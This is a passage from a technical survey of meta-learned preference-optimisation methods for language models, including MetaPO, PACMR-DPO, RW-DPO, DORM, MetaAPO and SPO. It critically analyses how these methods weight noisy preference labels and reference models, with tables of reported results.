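Other work on learned training rules suggests that overfitting depends on how the search is set up. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several outer levels for reinforcement learning. One evolved a neural network to replace part of PPO's loss, either on the ordinary ant task or on a set of simple arcade games. In another, the language model o3-mini proposed replacements as code, following DiscoPOP's procedure and starting from PPO. The evolved networks did better on the tasks used in the search, while the proposed formulas did best on new tasks. They attribute the formulas' performance on new tasks to their similarity to PPO, which people had designed to work widely. Each search was run only once.

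More varied training tasks can also help. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* describes Disco57, a learned update rule found in a search that used 57 Atari games. Without further changes, the rule performed well on collections of games not used in the search. Alfano and colleagues evolved each loss on one version of one robot's dataset, so their search did not penalise losses that suited only that robot. However, Disco57's new tasks were still games with exact scores, a smaller change than going from a robot to a language model.

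Evolving the loss function directly on a language model would avoid the transfer problem. Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Like RLHF, it has an explicit KL penalty, which they replaced with other Bregman divergences. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how models trained on the short programs performed on a different programming test.

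| Penalty | School mathematics | Short programs | New programming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 81.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Random neural mirror map | 85.1 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Evolved neural mirror map | 85.5 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

The evolved mirror map scored 0.4 and 0.7 points higher than a random one on the two tasks it was trained for, and a simple hand-designed penalty beat it in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a random mirror map is enough for most purposes. The neural mirror maps also used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for KL, so some of their gain over KL may come from the weaker penalty.

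The search was small, however, with 180 training runs for each task and only six random directions per outer step to adjust 380 parameters. At that ratio, the variance of the estimated gradient is about 60 times the squared length of the true gradient. The search rejected updates that did not improve the average score, which limits the damage from bad steps but does not help find better ones. Matching the 128 directions used on the ant would take 256 language-model runs for a single step, more than Yuan and colleagues used in a whole search.

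## Learning how much each preference pair counts

A learned loss function applies one formula to every preference pair. When some labels are wrong, another option is to keep the DPO loss and learn how much each pair should count. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, as are 20 to 40% of preferences in data for question answering, summarisation and dialogue.

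The outer level raises a pair's weight when training on that pair improves the outer score, so the weights depend heavily on what the score measures. MetaPO, by Li and colleagues, uses labelled validation pairs at the outer level, while PACMR-DPO, by Qu and colleagues, uses no labels there.

### How flipped labels shift the target

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Over many labels for this pair, the average DPO loss is lowest when the margin of A over B equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. Suppose errors then flip 30% of the labels at random. A label now favours A with probability $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.66/0.34)$, which is also about 0.66. The model still learns to rank A above B, but by a much smaller margin than people's actual preferences imply.

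Weights can undo this. Let $q$ be the probability that a label favours A, let $g_A$ be the pair's weight when its label favours A, and let $g_B$ be its weight when the label favours B. Qu and colleagues set the derivative of the weighted loss to zero and found the best margin:

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_A}{g_B}$$

The second term can cancel the shift. In the example, $u^*$ returns to 2.20 if labels for A count 4.6 times as much as labels for B. The more labels are wrong, the larger this ratio has to be:

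| Flipped labels | Labels favouring A | DPO's target margin | Weight ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 9 |

In the last row the labels contain no information, and the weights would have to supply the whole preference.

Qu and colleagues proved that an outer level can find the right ratio for every pair under idealised conditions. The outer labels must be correct. Whether a pair is assigned to the training set or the outer set must not depend on which answer is better, and every pair must have some chance of being assigned to either. The proof also assumes unlimited data, inner training that reaches its minimum, a weighting function that can take any form, and a model that can set the margin of one pair without affecting any other. Qu and colleagues present the theorem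 as showing what is possible in principle, since nobody knows the true preference or the flip rate for each pair. Most real pairs also have only one label, so there is no ratio to adjust within a pair, and the correction must come from other pairs that the model treats as similar.

In the formula, a weight that ignores which way the label points leaves $g_A/g_B$ at 1, so it does not change that pair's target, although it may make it easier for the model to fit other pairs. If the outer labels contain the same share of flips as the training labels, the outer loss is also lowest at 0.66. The ideal ratio is then 1, which leaves the target unchanged.

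### Using the model's own margin as evidence

A weighting rule has no access to the true preference, so most methods use the model's current margin as a stand-in. A pair gets a low weight if the model's ordering disagrees with its label. The simplest such rule sets the weight to $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin as labelled.

PACMR-DPO makes the rule adjustable. Its weight is $\sigma(am+b)$, and its weighting network produces $a$ and $b$ from the pair's margin and from the sum of its two implied rewards. To see what there is to learn, hold $a$ constant and set $b$ to zero. The ratio $g_A/g_B$ is then $e^{au}$, where $u$ is the margin of A over B, and the formula for the best margin becomes

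$$u = 0.66 + a\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{0.66}{1-a}$$

With $a=0$ there is no correction. With $a$ at about 0.7, the margin settles at the correct 2.20. With $a=1$, which is the fixed rule $\sigma(m)$, the equation has no solution, because every rise in the margin changes the weights so that the margin rises again. Qu and colleagues start their network from this rule.

The fixed rule multiplies DPO's gradient by $\sigma(m)$, which gives the gradient of a different loss, $\sigma(-m)$. For any margin, this loss and the loss for the opposite label add up to 1. If errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the average loss $L$ therefore becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon$, which has its minimum in the same place as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The rule therefore preserves the order of the answers but not the strength of the preference. It is still a strong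 baseline for learned rules.

### MetaPO

Li and colleagues argue that a pair's current margin is not enough to decide how much the pair should count. Two pairs may both have margins that imply 80% confidence in the label, but that confidence may have been stable throughout training for one pair and swung between 20% and 90% for the other. They take such swings as a sign that the label is wrong or arbitrary.

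MetaPO records three quantities for each pair:

- the margin;
- its volatility, which is the standard deviation of the pair's margin so far;
- the KL divergence between the model and the reference model on the pair's prompt.

It also keeps a moving average of each, in which a new reading counts for 10% and the old average for 90%. That makes six features, collected in a vector $s$. The weight is

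$$w(s) = \log\big(1+e^{\,v\cdot s+c}\big)$$

with six coefficients $v$ and one constant $c$. The outer level adjusts these seven numbers to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{validation pairs}) - 0.1\times(\text{average margin of the validation pairs in the right order})$$

The validation pairs are a random 3% of the training data, spread across levels of difficulty. The second term rewards the model for widening margins that are already positive. Li and colleagues added it to keep the model from forgetting what it has learned.

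They trained three models and compared MetaPO with DPO and with FocalPO, which uses a fixed power of $\sigma(m)$ as its weight. Each entry is the average of three runs. The corrected rates are adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | Test | DPO | FocalPO | MetaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected | 20.6 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
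| | Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 47.5 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected | 48.2 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 34.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected | 55.8 | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| | Arena-Hard | 41.2 | 43.8 | 45.1 |

MetaPO won every comparison, beating FocalPO by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Li and colleagues write that the gains increase with model size, but in the table, the 70-billion-parameter model has the smallest lead on two of the three measures. On a larger and probably noisier dataset of 161,000 pairs, MetaPO led FocalPO by 1.6 points.

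MetaPO adds about 5% to training time and needs only 40 bytes per pair for its records. Updating the rule every 10 steps instead of every 100 raised the extra time to 13% without improving the result. Larger weighting networks, with up to 2,145 parameters, did not improve the result by more than the variation between runs.

Among pairs in the right order, MetaPO gave an average weight of 0.93 to those with low volatility and 0.48 to those with high volatility. FocalPO weighted the two groups almost equally, at 0.82 and 0.84. For example, one prompt was "Should I invest in cryptocurrency?", and the answer labelled as preferred was about decentralisation, while the other was about risks. Li and colleagues judged both answers reasonable. MetaPO gave this pair a weight of 0.39 and FocalPO gave it 0.83.

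Pairs that the model persistently ordered against their labels got a weight of only 0.09. Many of these labels are presumably wrong, but the group also includes correctly labelled pairs that are hard for the model, and the rule nearly removes both. To check the weights, Li and colleagues collected human quality ratings for 100 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with MetaPO's weights and 0.41 with FocalPO's. Li and colleagues report that this difference is significant ($p=0.012$), though the usual test for two independent correlations would give a p-value of about 0.11 with so few pairs.

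### Where MetaPO's gains come from

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|
| Full MetaPO | 51.6 |
| Without the margin term in the outer loss | 50.3 |
| Without reference-model features | 50.4 |
| Without margin features | 49.2 |
| Without volatility features | 48.7 |
| Current values only, no history | 48.1 |
| Full MetaPO, 10% of validation labels flipped | 50.9 |
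| Full MetaPO, 20% of validation labels flipped | 49.8 |
| FocalPO | 49.8 |
| DPO | 47.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that history matters most, since without it the learned rule does worse than FocalPO's fixed one. However, it is unclear how much history the features contain. The published algorithm updates a pair's record only when the pair appears in a training batch, which happens once in each of the three passes through the data. A pair would therefore have no history during the first pass, yet MetaPO already led FocalPO by 1.8 points at the end of that pass, the same margin as at the end of training. Li and colleagues may have taken readings more often than the algorithm indicates, since one of their case studies follows a pair at steps 100, 300 and 500, all within the first pass of about 1,900 steps.

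The margin term accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points by which MetaPO leads FocalPO. This is awkward for the idea that the outer level succeeds by fitting validation pairs, because the term ignores pairs in the wrong order and has no upper limit. A simple case shows its effect. Suppose all validation pairs are alike, the model gives each the same margin $u$ in favour of the better answer, and a share $p$ of the labels agree. If both terms use the same margin, the outer loss is lowest where

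$$\sigma(u) = p + 0.1$$

With $p=0.66$, as in the example with 30% flips, the target rises from 0.66 to 1.15, which is closer to the true 2.20, so the term makes up for some of the noise. With $p$ at 0.9 or above, the outer loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin widens. (As printed, the formula also multiplies the margin by β a second time inside the DPO loss, which would make the extra term relatively stronger.) The term may therefore help on noisy data and overshoot on clean data. No published test separates the two effects.

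MetaPO does not fix the sum of the weights, so the outer level could most easily widen margins by raising all of them. This does not seem to have happened, because the weights Li and colleagues report lie between 0.09 and 0.94. They also point out that the rule's learned coefficient for past deviation from the reference model is negative, which discourages drift. MetaPO refused 90% of 200 harmful prompts, about the same as DPO.

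### Errors shared by the training and validation pairs

A validation set made of a random 3% of the training data has the same kinds of wrong labels as the rest. An outer level that fitted these pairs perfectly would leave the shift in place, as the formula for the best margin showed. One that only follows the gradient is affected less, because random errors partly cancel. If 30% of validation labels are flipped, 70% of the pairs push the weights in the right direction and 30% in the wrong one, so at a margin of zero the signal keeps its direction and 40% of its strength. A rule with seven parameters also has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes.

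Li and colleagues answer the concern with the flipped-label runs in the table. Flipping a tenth of the validation labels lowered performance by 0.7 points, which they describe as resilience. But flipping a fifth removed the whole advantage over FocalPO, which needs no validation pairs, and a fifth is at the low end of estimated error rates in real preference data. The flips were also added to any errors already in the "clean" validation set, whose pairs came from UltraFeedback.

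Errors with a common cause do not cancel out. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the validation pairs also favour length, and the outer level gives more weight to training pairs that do the same. MetaPO's gains remained after AlpacaEval's length correction, which is some evidence that length bias was not their main cause. A lower DPO loss on validation pairs also need not mean better answers.

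### PACMR-DPO

Qu and colleagues set out to avoid the need for trustworthy outer labels. Their outer score asks only that the model judge a pair the same way after a change in wording. For each outer update:

1. The algorithm takes a sample of training pairs and ignores their labels. Software has translated each prompt from English to Chinese and back, while the two answers stay as they were.
2. The model's margin on the original prompt gives a probability that one answer is better. If the model is less than 60% sure either way, the algorithm drops the pair.
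3. For the remaining pairs, the answer that the model favours becomes a temporary label, known as a pseudo-label.
4. The outer loss is the DPO loss on the translated prompt with this pseudo-label. It is low when the model confidently favours the same answer again.

The outer gradient then adjusts the network that produces the weights, once every ten training steps.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and to respond in Anthropic HH dialogues, after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference labels at random. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a standard DPO model. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the percentage of wins, so because of ties a method can be ahead of DPO with a figure below 50. rDPO and Dr. DPO are hand-designed losses for noisy labels, and Qu and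 colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate.

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Learned weights, clean outer pairs | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

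With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Qu and colleagues report results from a single random seed. PACMR-DPO has a clear lead over the fixed rule in three of the six columns: summaries at 20% and 40%, and dialogue at 30%. In the other three, the two methods are level or within about three points of each other. For dialogue at 40%, every method in the table gets roughly the same result.

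The method in the row with clean outer pairs uses the same weighting network, but its outer score is the DPO loss on 256 or 512 pairs whose labels three language models checked. PACMR-DPO did better than this method in four columns and slightly worse in two. Qu and colleagues suggest that so few pairs may not represent the full range of preferences, even if their labels are accurate.

The confidence threshold of 60% affects how PACMR-DPO compares with Dr. DPO. For summaries at 20% noise, PACMR-DPO would have lost to Dr. DPO with a threshold of 55%, which gave a win rate of 54.6%, or 70%, which gave 50.9%. Qu and colleagues chose 60% after comparing the three values, apparently using the same win rates that they report as results.

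### What the learned weights achieved

The researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they could check which pairs lost weight. The last column below shows the share of the total weight that still went to flipped pairs, calculated from the average weights and the flip rate.

| Task | Flipped labels | Weight of unflipped pairs | Weight of flipped pairs | Flipped share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
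| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

For summaries, the weights cut the effective flip rate from 20% to 10% and from 30% to 20%. For dialogue with a 40% flip rate, they barely changed the effective rate, yet PACMR-DPO won 41% of comparisons with DPO and lost only 17%. Part of its benefit must therefore come from something other than telling flipped pairs from unflipped ones. It may come from the fact that any weight of this form reduces the influence of pairs with large negative margins, which DPO weights most heavily.

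The ratio between the two weights also moves in the wrong direction as noise increases. For a 90% preference, the theorem requires the ratio to rise from 3.2 at 20% noise to 6.5 at 40%, but the learned ratio for summaries fell from 2.2 to 1.4. The averages include many close calls, for which the right ratio is nearer to 1. This could explain why the learned ratios are low, but not why they fall, because close calls do not become more common when labels get noisier. The correction weakens when it is needed most because a model trained on noisier labels has less reliable margins. Qu and colleagues add that a single pass through the data may be too short for the weights to separate.

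### Consistent mistakes

A model can consistently prefer the wrong answer across the original and translated prompts, and the outer loss does not penalise this. If the model's margin for answer A is 0.5 with both prompts, the outer loss is 0.474. If both margins double to 1, the loss falls to 0.313, whichever answer is better. Like MetaPO's margin term, the outer loss rewards confidence without limit. It also uses no outside information about which answer people prefer. The theorem that motivates the method assumes clean outer labels, so it does not cover PACMR-DPO as tested.

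Qu and colleagues tested the consistency signal with a DPO model they had trained on the original, unflipped labels. On dialogue pairs that passed the 60% threshold, the model preferred the same answer after translation 97.2% of the time, but its choice matched the dataset's label only 75.6% of the time. Even if every changed choice fell on a pair the model had got wrong, it would have repeated at least 88% of its mistakes. For summaries, the figures were 94.1% and 82.7%, so it would have repeated at least 66%. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the original labels, but a model partway through training on flipped labels would probably do worse than this one.

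They argue that the signal only has to be right more often than not, and that the threshold makes it more accurate. At a threshold of 70%, accuracy on dialogue rose to 83.6%, but only 28% of pairs remained. They describe consistency as a proxy when clean outer labels are unavailable. The results support this use when labels are flipped at random, because random flips cannot teach a model a consistent false preference. None of their experiments tested errors with a common cause, such as a preference for long or flattering responses, which a model would learn and then repeat after translation.

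### Weights without an outer level

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) later introduced RW-DPO, which gets similar robustness without a second training signal. Each pair has a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, the assumed probability that its label is correct rather than reversed. A pair with $w$ at ½ has no effect on training, and one with $w$ below ½ trains the model to prefer the response labelled as worse.

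Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then divides all margins by their typical spread. It keeps $w$ at 1 for pairs where the model's ranking matches the label or only mildly contradicts it, and lowers $w$ for the rest by a fixed formula. It then resumes training and repeats these steps. A penalty on low values of $w$ keeps the algorithm from down-weighting every pair whose label contradicts the model's ranking.

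Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 pairs. Their comparison is stricter than Qu and colleagues' because they compare their model with a DPO model trained without flipped labels. PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects each pair by its margin.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
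| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not fall as more pairs were flipped, and both methods beat DPO even when no pairs were flipped. Yet RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. As with PACMR-DPO for dialogue, the good win rates do not seem to require accurate detection.

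The accuracy of detecting flipped labels is also limited. Luo and colleagues proved that, with one label per pair and even odds that it is flipped, the best possible guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true margin. This probability is 10% for a 90% preference and 50% for an even split. The limit holds even when the true preferences are known, so a learned weighting rule cannot do better.

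No published test compares RW-DPO with MetaPO or PACMR-DPO on the same data. For random flips, though, these results make it doubtful that an outer level is worth its complexity. (A very small one remains even here, since Luo and colleagues chose the point at which weights start to fall by comparing the validation loss for three values.)

Label errors with a common cause are the stronger argument for an outer level. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues made label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. DPO's error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.59, and the best robust method reduced it only to 0.57, compared with 0.15 for training on correct labels. Methods that rely on the model's own disagreement with a label cannot detect an error that the model has learned, but outer pairs without that error could reveal it.

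### Methods that use trusted outer data

*Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) combines a small, clean outer set with three signals about each pair: the difference in how predictable the two answers are to the model, the pair's DPO loss, and the model's uncertainty from word to word. A small network turns these signals into a weight for the pair. With 30% of labels flipped in the Golden HH dataset, the trained Llama-2-7B model ordered 97.1% of test pairs correctly. Using predictability alone gave 95.8%, loss alone 88.4% and uncertainty alone 84.7%, so most of the result comes from predictability. The test measures how well the model orders given answers, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better ones.

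DORM, a method by Zhang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each example when training a reward model. Its initial estimate of a weight is higher when the reward model is uncertain about the example and lower when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Unlike MetaPO, which treats instability as a warning, DORM treats uncertainty as a sign that there is something to learn, provided the label looks plausible.

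DORM then refines the weights without second derivatives or a trial step. It trains two copies of the reward model, one on the weighted training data and the other on the training data and a validation set. If the second copy has a lower loss on an example, learning from the validation set has helped with that example, so DORM raises the example's weight. A penalty keeps the weights near the initial estimates.

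A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained on 50,000 examples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a rival trained on at least ten times as much data. In a separate comparison of the method's parts, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the initial estimates alone 86.4%, the outer level alone 89.1% and both together 90.2%. The first two also had the 3,500 validation examples in their training data, so the outer level's gain did not come from extra data. The improvement carried over to DPO, where a Mistral-7B model trained on labels from DORM's reward model won 61.2% of comparisons with one trained on labels from the ordinary reward model, as judged by a third reward model.

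Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that poor validation labels would lead to poor weights, and they recommend paying for accurate labels, since the validation set is small. To save computation, they gave one weight to each of their five datasets instead of one to each example. During training, the weight of the human-labelled HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, built to counter common biases in judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues read the fall as a sign of noisy data, but it could also mean that the validation set contained few cases in which those biases matter.

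## Learning the data mix, the reference model and β

A weight changes how much the model learns from an existing pair. An outer level can also choose which new pairs to create, which reference model to use, and the value of β, which controls how far the model can move from that reference.

### MetaAPO

Most preference datasets contain answers written by other models, which may differ a lot from what the current model would write. Its own new answers fit better, but generating and judging them takes time. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, trained a small network to choose between the two sources for each prompt. Their method, MetaAPO, is unrelated to MetaPO despite the name. Each round works as follows:

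1. For every stored pair, the algorithm computes the score $\ell=\log\sigma(\text{margin})$. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so it is always negative and rises towards zero as the model comes to agree with the label.
2. The network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units, turns the score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
3. With probability $1-w$, the model writes eight new answers to the prompt. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair. Otherwise the prompt drops out for that round.
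4. The model trains on the stored pair and the new pair together.
5. After every eight training steps, the algorithm freezes the model and updates the network, using the pairs from those steps.

The training loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\ell_{\text{stored}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{new}}\,\big]$$

Yang and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary DPO because, if it were still identical to the reference model, every stored pair would score −0.693 and the network could not distinguish them.

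In step 5 the network minimises the same loss. With $\phi$ for its parameters, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{stored}})\,\nabla_\phi w\big]$$

Gradient descent moves $w$ in the opposite direction to this gradient, so $w$ falls when the new pair scores higher and rises when the stored pair does. Suppose the stored pair has a margin of −0.5 and the new one a margin of 0.5, which gives scores of −0.974 and −0.474. At $w=0.5$ the loss is 0.724, and lowering $w$ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.574.

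A higher score means only that the model already agrees with the label, not that the label is right or that the model has more to learn from the pair. Because the two weights sum to one, the network cannot lower its loss by setting both to zero, but it can do so by giving more weight to the higher-scoring pair. MetaAPO has no held-out pairs to correct this, and the network's update does not account for how the weights will change the model. Yang and colleagues proved that the network approaches the best possible weights as it sees more pairs, but only as measured by this same loss.

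They trained two models on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as judge. Online DPO trains only on new answers from the current model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 25.2 | 28.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| SimPO | 37.3 | 38.2 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 54.6 |
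| Online DPO | 43.8 | 40.0 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| PPO | 45.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 55.1 |
| MetaAPO | 47.5 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

MetaAPO came first in every column. Its AlpacaEval lead of about one point over Online DPO on Qwen is less than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the Llama model's score fell from 71.0 before preference training to 68.2 with MetaAPO and 63.4 with Online DPO.

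MetaAPO generated and labelled new answers for only 58% as many prompts as Online DPO, which is the 42% saving in annotation that Yang and colleagues report. The saving is in computing, since a reward model does the labelling: the whole run took 186 minutes on eight GPUs instead of 395. (The stored pairs did not involve people either. Yang and colleagues describe such data as human-annotated, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.)

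The balance between the two pairs mattered most. Fixing $w$ at 0.5 in the loss lowered the Llama model's win rate from 47.5% to 39.3%, below that of Online DPO. Replacing the network with a fixed formula gave 43.1%, and using a frozen copy of the finished network gave 45.0%. Generating answers for every prompt gave 46.1%, so selecting prompts mainly saved time.

### How far MetaAPO trusts the reward model

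The reward model labels every new pair, so $1-w$ is also its share of the training signal for that prompt. The network's loss does not measure whether those labels are correct. As the model being trained learns from the labels, it will tend to agree with them more, which raises $\ell_{\text{new}}$, lowers $w$ and increases the reward model's share. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers and the model being trained learns to prefer them too, their agreement increases the reward model's share.

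Yang and colleagues' plots are consistent with this. Over three rounds, the network steadily lowered the weight of stored pairs that the model already ranked in the labelled order. Under their rule, a lower weight makes generation more likely, although they describe the decline as avoiding redundant generation.

The choice of reward model also affected results more than the outer level did. When Yang and colleagues switched to a public reward model trained on other data, MetaAPO's Arena-Hard score on Llama rose from 43.9 to 55.2. Its lead over PPO was 3.1 points with the original reward model and 1.1 with the public one.

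### Stable Preference Optimization

Some methods have two levels in the mathematical sense but do not learn any part of the training procedure. One example is the method in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, which Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed to stop DPO from making chosen answers less likely. To see where the lost probability goes, they trained a small Qwen model on the question "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct answers as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected. The correct answers became likelier and the wrong ones less likely, but the answer the model had originally favoured, which was in neither group, also became likelier.

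Their remedy, SPO, puts the DPO loss on the upper level and supervised fine-tuning on the lower:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta,\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi=\arg\min_{\phi'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,\phi')$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's original weights and $\theta$ for the LoRA adapters added to them. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the negative log-probability of good answers. The adapters should learn the preferences while the original weights stay as good as possible at imitating. (The upper level also has a penalty on gradient sizes, whose strength made little difference.)

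Solving the lower level afresh at every step would take too long, so Jian and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,\phi) - \min_{\phi'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,\phi')\big]$$

The algorithm estimates the minimum by copying the original weights and taking a single gradient step on the copy. The copy is still close to the original, so the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel in the adapters' gradient. In practice, SPO is therefore close to DPO plus an imitation term that acts on the original weights.

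| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | then DPO | then SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school mathematics | 44.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 50.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, first judge | 44.5 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, second judge | 43.4 | 48.1 | 51.0 |

In the mathematics experiments, SPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's, which may account for some of the difference. Jian and colleagues also report that SPO beat a version of DPO with an ordinary imitation term, which is a closer comparison.

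Both levels of SPO adjust the model's own parameters. Jian and colleagues set β, $\lambda$ and the number of lower-level steps by hand, and do not adjust them during the run based on measurements of the trained model. All of SPO is therefore an inner level by the definition used here. An outer level could tune $\lambda$. In Jian and colleagues' tests, mathematics accuracy rose with $\lambda$ at first, then dropped slightly at larger values.

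### Weighting several reference models

DPO normally measures drift from one reference model, but the loss extends easily to several:

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{k}), \qquad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

An earlier method set each $\alpha_k$ by the reference model's confidence, which is the gap between the log-probabilities it gives the two answers, whichever it favours. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested four alternatives. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven reference models of up to 14 billion parameters. Two methods fixed the weights before training, one by each reference model's average confidence on validation pairs and the other by its accuracy on them. A third updated the weights during training, using confidence on the previous batch.

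The fourth was a bandit, a procedure that learns which of several options pays off by trying them. It starts by crediting each reference model with, for example, five successes and five failures. At every training step:

1. It draws a plausible success rate for each reference model from that model's record, with more random variation when the record is short.
2. It takes one DPO step with the reference model that drew the highest rate.
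3. It compares the trained model's accuracy on a random sample of validation pairs before and after the step. A rise adds one success to the record, and anything else adds one failure.

The outer variable is the choice of reference model, and the outer score is the change in validation accuracy.

All four alternatives ordered more test pairs correctly than the original weights did. But on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, ordinary DPO with a single reference model beat every mixture for six of the seven choices of model. The exception was Phi-3 Medium, the largest, which was often wrong with high confidence and received most of the weight when models were weighted by confidence. On UltraFeedback, only weighting by accuracy beat the single models, and only slightly.

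The bandit received little useful feedback. In at least 30 to 40% of steps, validation accuracy did not change, which counted as a failure. Runs lasted 100 or 200 steps, so each reference model was tried only about 14 or 29 times on average. The final success rates were almost unrelated to how well each reference model worked alone.

DPO's formula suggests that the bandit may also have been choosing between seven nearly identical steps. A reference model only adds a constant to each pair's margin, so changing the model alters the size of that pair's gradient but not its direction. Wu and Echarghaoui also divided log-probabilities by answer length, which makes these constants small. At a β of 0.1, a shift of 1 per token changes a pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to about 0.48.

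Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference model is probably enough and that it mainly serves to keep the text coherent. But their test only measured how well the trained model ranks given answers, so it could not detect differences in coherence or drift. They also used a small model and 5,000 training pairs, and did not fully tune β.

A reference model can also change during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes TR-DPO, which either replaces the reference model with the current model at fixed intervals or gradually blends the two. These updates follow a schedule and need no outer score. But each one changes the model from which DPO measures drift, so the distance from the original model can keep growing.

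### Adapting β during training

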